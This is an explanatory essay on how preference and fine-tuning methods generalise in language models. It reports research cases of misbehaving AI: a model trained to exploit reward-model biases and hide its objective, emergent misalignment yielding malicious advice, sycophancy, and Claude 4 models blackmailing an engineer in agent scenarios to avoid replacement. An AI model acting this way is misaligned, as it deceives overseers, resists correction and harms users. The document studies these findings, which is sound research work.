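The distribution of examples across subjects explains part of this. Chosen answers in Dolci have more elaborate formatting across many subjects, so the pairs push the model toward such formatting almost everywhere. The planted goblins probably worked similarly. If the researchers took their 5% of prompts from many subjects, nothing in the data connected goblins with any particular one. The examples of flattery, by contrast, were mostly about physics.

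What DPO teaches also depends on the model's existing representations. A training step mainly affects prompts that the model processes similarly to the training prompt, so the flattery can stay confined to nonsensical physics questions if the model represents them as a distinct kind of request. Arora, Schluter and colleagues found in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that training a model to express one value can change how it expresses others, and that some values make models more sycophantic. In the emergent misalignment work covered in the next section, narrow training data changed behaviour on unrelated subjects.

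How widely a behaviour appears does not show whether the model has learned a general rule or only changed the probabilities of a few words. The goblin habit appeared everywhere, but it was little more than a tendency to use certain words. Bhalla and colleagues could reduce it by removing individual tokens from the training signal, a method that worked less well for broader traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. The flattery was limited to one type of question, but the model had to recognise that type and respond to the person asking. It might do so using an abstract concept of pseudo-profundity, or just words like "quantum" and "consciousness".

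So the breadth of DPO's effects alone doesn't show which of the three views is right. But narrow effects are evidence against a simple version of reuse, in which DPO turns an existing concept such as flattery up or down for every prompt. If the concept was involved, training must have changed when the model uses it.

### Whether a predicted feature is a learned concept

According to Goodfire's announcement, training will move the model towards or away from the concepts found in a dataset. The R² of 0.9 supports a more limited claim, because the researchers measured features on the answers the models wrote before and after DPO. If the new answers contain more headings, features for headings will be more active, whatever caused the model to write them. A model that had memorised a separate habit for each type of prompt could match the predictions as well as one that had learned a general preference.

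The invented links are a good example. Suppose a feature for web addresses is active on 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones. The prediction that it will become more active after DPO could be correct whether the model has learned to direct people to reliable help or to write text that looks like a link. Almost all of the model's links were fake, which suggests the second, although a model with 8 billion parameters might not have learned the right addresses even if it had learned to offer help.

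Good predictions can sometimes be made without access to the model's concepts. In the Olmo study, ordinary text embeddings predicted changes in values surprisingly well, and for SFT they did better than the model's hidden states. The hidden states were more useful for DPO and for narrow datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on faulty computer code, some of its safety-related values declined. The embeddings reflected only harmless programming requests and failed to predict this decline. The hidden states predicted it moderately well, so in this case how the model represented the data affected what it learned.

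Like the adapter that Ferrao and colleagues trained, Goodfire's method can use only features that the model already had. Its success suggests that much of DPO's effect on these prompts can be described with those features, as the reuse view predicts. But if DPO taught the model a new rule, the method would either miss it or describe it as a mixture of old concepts.

Interventions during training are stronger evidence because they test whether a concept's signal in the data affects what the model learns, but they can still be hard to interpret. In one version, Bhalla and colleagues steered the model towards refusal while it trained on the chosen answers. The refusal direction then had less effect on the finished model, perhaps because training had fitted the data partly by weakening the direction's influence.

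A sharper test would separate the concept from the words that usually express it, by asking the physics-flattering model pseudo-profound questions in plain language and serious questions full of the usual jargon. The model should flatter only users who ask the first kind of question if it has learned to respond to pseudo-profundity, and only those who ask the second kind if it has learned to respond to vocabulary.

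## Training that spreads beyond its examples

The most direct way to find out whether a model has learned a rule is to test it on cases left out of its training, such as economics questions for the model that flattered people about physics. But a positive result could also come from a concept the model already had that covers both the trained and held-out cases. A new general rule is the better explanation only when nothing else connects them.

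### A rule that came partly from documents

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic came close to meeting that condition in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They drew up a list of 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The biases have so little in common that a model could hardly guess one from the others.

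Researchers first trained the model on generated documents that presented these reward-model biases as research findings. They next trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, partly on preference pairs, and then trained it not to reveal its objective. The finished model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had kept out of the preference training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective, and three worked it out. Their tools included sparse autoencoder features, some of which activated on text about reward-model biases.

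It is hard to credit the preference pairs with this result because the documents described all the biases, including the held-out ones, as things that reward models like. Pairs about computer code can't teach a model that recipes should contain chocolate, so the model must have learned about the held-out biases from the documents. At most, the pairs could have taught the model to connect what reward models like with its own answers.

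The general pattern was in the model before preference training began, so this is closer to reusing a pattern than to learning a new rule from rankings. The features are not evidence against this, since training on documents about reward-model biases would probably create features for those biases anyway. The study is still strong evidence that training on some cases can change behaviour on others that share no wording with them.

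Other researchers at Anthropic now use the effect on purpose. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave models documents describing the character they wanted the models to have. They hoped that fine-tuning on a few of that character's traits would then bring out the others.

### Identical examples, different values

Any set of examples fits more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed how much this matters by giving two models the same fine-tuning data but different documents beforehand. (A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave.)

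The experiment started with two copies of the base Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on documents saying that an assistant liked certain cheeses because it valued affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same tastes to pro-American values. Both then went through SFT on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model then consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

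Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly on new subjects. So the conversations about cheese strengthened a preference about art, but the documents determined which preference it was.

Probability theory gives a simple picture of why. For two rules A and B,

P(A given examples) ÷ P(B given examples) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(examples if A) ÷ P(examples if B)]

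Suppose the documents make affordability three times as plausible as pro-American values. If every cheese example is equally likely under both rules, the last ratio is 1, and affordability is still three times as plausible after 1,000 examples. But suppose one conversation favors an expensive American cheese over a cheap French one, and this choice has a 10% probability under affordability and 90% under pro-American values. That single example makes pro-American values three times as plausible as affordability. Training a network doesn't calculate these probabilities, but the formula shows why adding examples that are equally likely under both rules can't settle which one a model learns.

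Preference pairs have the same problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%.

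| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Pairs in which the user is right fit both the rule "agree with users who are right" and the rule "agree with users". Only the other pairs can separate these rules, and the datasets conflict on those pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset with many valid claims could reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward. They didn't test this by training on the pairs. Their training experiment instead used a language model to grade answers against written criteria. Criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points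 compared with criteria that played those values down.

A model can also learn to behave well only when an irrelevant cue is present. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model built with supervised fine-tuning that approximated a mixture of different policies. Reinforcement learning on questions with one of two formatting tags then reduced its performance on identical questions with the other tag to zero. The model was designed to make such failures possible, so the result provides little evidence about how often they happen. But it does show that training can change which existing behaviour a model displays without improving the behaviour itself.

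### Giving reasons as well as examples

If examples fit more than one rule, explaining the reasons behind them might help a model learn the intended one. Both Anthropic teams tested this on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an autonomous agent does something unethical in a fictional scenario. In one scenario, the agent learns that it may be replaced and can blackmail an engineer to prevent this.

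Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
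| Good behaviour in similar scenarios (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These conversations were therefore much less similar to the test scenarios, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from similar scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. For the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

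The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. But the answers with reasons may also have been longer or better in other ways. A model that has learned to write about ethics will also do so in the test, and that text influences everything it writes afterwards. This could make the model behave better even if it had learned a way of writing rather than a principle.

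Li and colleagues separated reasons from behaviour more cleanly, by putting the reasons in documents and the behaviour in ordinary conversations. Training on the documents and then the conversations reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents first, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

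More detailed rules can work as well as reasons in some respects. Li and colleagues compared a spec that only stated five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that split the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions improved generalisation. They differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

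Neither team trained mainly on rankings, but *Teaching Claude Why* reports a finding about ordinary preference training. The vast majority of Anthropic's training of the Claude 4 models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was standard RLHF on chat conversations without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used models for chat, but in the agent scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that this training didn't adequately cover such situations and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

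This counts against the idea that RLHF on chat had taught the models a general principle against harming people. Even adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed made harmlessness training carry over somewhat better. These changes shouldn't have mattered if the models had already learned such a principle.

### From bad advice to a bad character

The effects of some fine-tuning spread widely even when no documents state the rule. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

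The model did not become malicious when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request framed it as educational, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The educational version is the more important control because its answers also contain insecure code, so becoming more likely to write such code can't be what made the model malicious. The two sets of insecure examples imply different kinds of assistant, since giving someone flawed code they didn't ask for suggests carelessness or malice, while giving it to a teacher who requested it doesn't.

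Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset produced broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not produce broad misalignment.

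These experiments all used SFT on example answers. The team also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with another model as the grader. Rewarding incorrect answers also made o3-mini misaligned, even though a reward is a number, with no malicious text to imitate. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and may draw on a representation that the model already has. These results show what fine-tuning can do, but none of the experiments tested preference data in the form of ranked pairs.

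To look for that representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states, using text from its pretraining data. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and, from the features that were more active in the misaligned model, picked the 1,000 of most interest. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's hidden states and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.

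The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, because this makes the bad advice more likely and so reduces the training loss, but the same character also recommends robbing banks. This explanation fits the reuse view closely, and steering in both directions is good causal evidence for it. However, the autoencoder had learned its features from the original model's response to pretraining text, so the search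 favoured concepts that model already had and could have missed a new one. The ten features are also an incomplete explanation, because none of them alone produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model.

The broad misalignment was easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training can therefore reduce the general misalignment without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code, which suggests that the original fine-tuning had taught the model both.

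*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives further evidence of a common cause. On prompts outside their training subject, models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The researchers also measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. On ten validation pairs with answers from the medical model, the average shift was 0.290 for the medical model, 0.296 for finance and 0.290 for sport. Fine-tuning on the three subjects moved the models almost equally far towards the same answers, though ten pairs is a very small test.

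### Rewards for correct maths answers

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct maths answers can also improve a model on other subjects, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues described earlier. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the features responsible. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, either by SFT on a larger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward that did not depend on human preference. They then used crosscoders to compare the resulting models.

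The base and trained models shared most features under both methods. SFT produced many more features that seemed specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the existing features and changed their strength. The set-up could have exaggerated this contrast, because the learning rate was 50 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning, and the crosscoders used the penalty on length that can make old features look new.

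For each of five question-answering tests, Shi and colleagues then took the questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model on these questions, and kept those that appeared in all five tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Fixing them at a high value in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the answers.

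The researchers conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of general features that use it. They may be right, but the choice of questions favours this result. The base model got all of them wrong and the trained model got all of them right, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. On LogiQA, a four-option test that was not used to choose the features, the base models improved by 23% and 24%, slightly less than the 25% expected from random guessing. On PIQA, which has two options, they improved by 28% and 33%, also below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing can't explain some of the other gains, such as 56% on SciQ, a science test with four options. A comparison with equally large changes to random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the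 chosen ones.

Some of the improvement on other subjects may also come from learning to handle the test format. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% before reinforcement learning, about what guessing would give, and 50.5% after. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training. Reinforcement learning left it at 76.1%, while SFT cut it to 30.1%, so in that case reinforcement learning avoided damage rather than spreading a new ability.

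### What spreads from ranked pairs alone

Three studies from 2026 used DPO to train models on preference pairs about one value or one kind of bias, without documents describing a wider rule, and then measured the effect on other values or biases. In all three, the effects spread, but not as they would if the models had learned a principle well.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say who is the better teacher. Half of the questions give enough information to answer. For the rest, the correct choice is an option such as "Not answerable". They trained three chat models on 7,694 pairs made only from the gender questions, then tested them on other subjects, such as age, religion and physical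 appearance.

When the text contained the answer, accuracy rose on every subject, by an average of 26.4 points for Mistral 7B, 11.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When it didn't, the average gain was only about 3 points, and all three models became significantly worse on questions about physical appearance. A model that had learned to rely on evidence instead of stereotypes should have improved on both kinds of question. The models may have become more likely to name a person, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't.

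Learning the format also contributed. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. On unanswerable questions, its share of valid replies rose by 4 to 10 points on most subjects, while its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average. Better formatting could account for the entire gain in accuracy.

Arora and colleagues trained eight models on pairs selected for one of 15 values, including honesty, humour, deception and violence. Related values often became more common in the models' answers too, and sometimes so did contrasting ones. Training on any of the 15 made models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. Because such different values had this same side effect, it probably doesn't come from the meaning of any one of them. It could come from something the preferred answers have in common, or from DPO itself. The selection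 of pairs was also imprecise for some values. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in only 38% of the empathy examples they checked and 54% of the curiosity examples.

The broadest test is by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied SFT using data with no examples relevant to the values under study. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding unnecessary padding. Each value had 4,000 preference pairs, none shared with another value. They tested every copy on 66 values, using scenarios in which two values recommended different actions.

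They measured how far training on one value moved a model towards another:

- if agreement with the second value rose, transfer = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate);
- if it fell, transfer = (new rate − old rate) ÷ old rate.

If a model acts on a value 60% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the transfer is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. If the rate instead drops to 45%, the transfer is −0.15 ÷ 0.6 = −0.25.

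Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these numbers before the value training. For each value, they had the base model write answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, then subtracted the average hidden state on the opposing answers from the average on the supporting ones to get a direction. Across the DPO models and a matching set trained with SFT, the similarity between two values' directions had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the transfer between them. The similarity between written descriptions of the values, measured with a text-embedding model, had a correlation of only 0.05. The embedding model did much better on example answers than on descriptions, so it did not cause the low correlation.

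What a model learned from pairs about honesty, for example, spread mainly to values that it already represented in a similar way, and the spread depended little on the principle's meaning as people would write it down. The reuse view predicts this pattern. The correlation fell far short, however, of the 0.89 that a perfect measure of this kind could have reached. New rules could explain part of the gap, but so could poor estimates of the directions.

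Some of the transfer may also have come directly from the data, for example if the more honest answer in a pair was usually also the more concise one. Liu and colleagues chose pairs that differed clearly in the intended value, but the two answers could still have differed in other ways.

In a further experiment, researchers trained 64 copies of Qwen3-8B with DPO, each on six values at once. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation and tested whether the model followed it. Models trained on values with similar directions resisted more often (a correlation of 0.43), whereas similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant effect. A set of values that seems coherent in writing may therefore be much less coherent as the model represents it.
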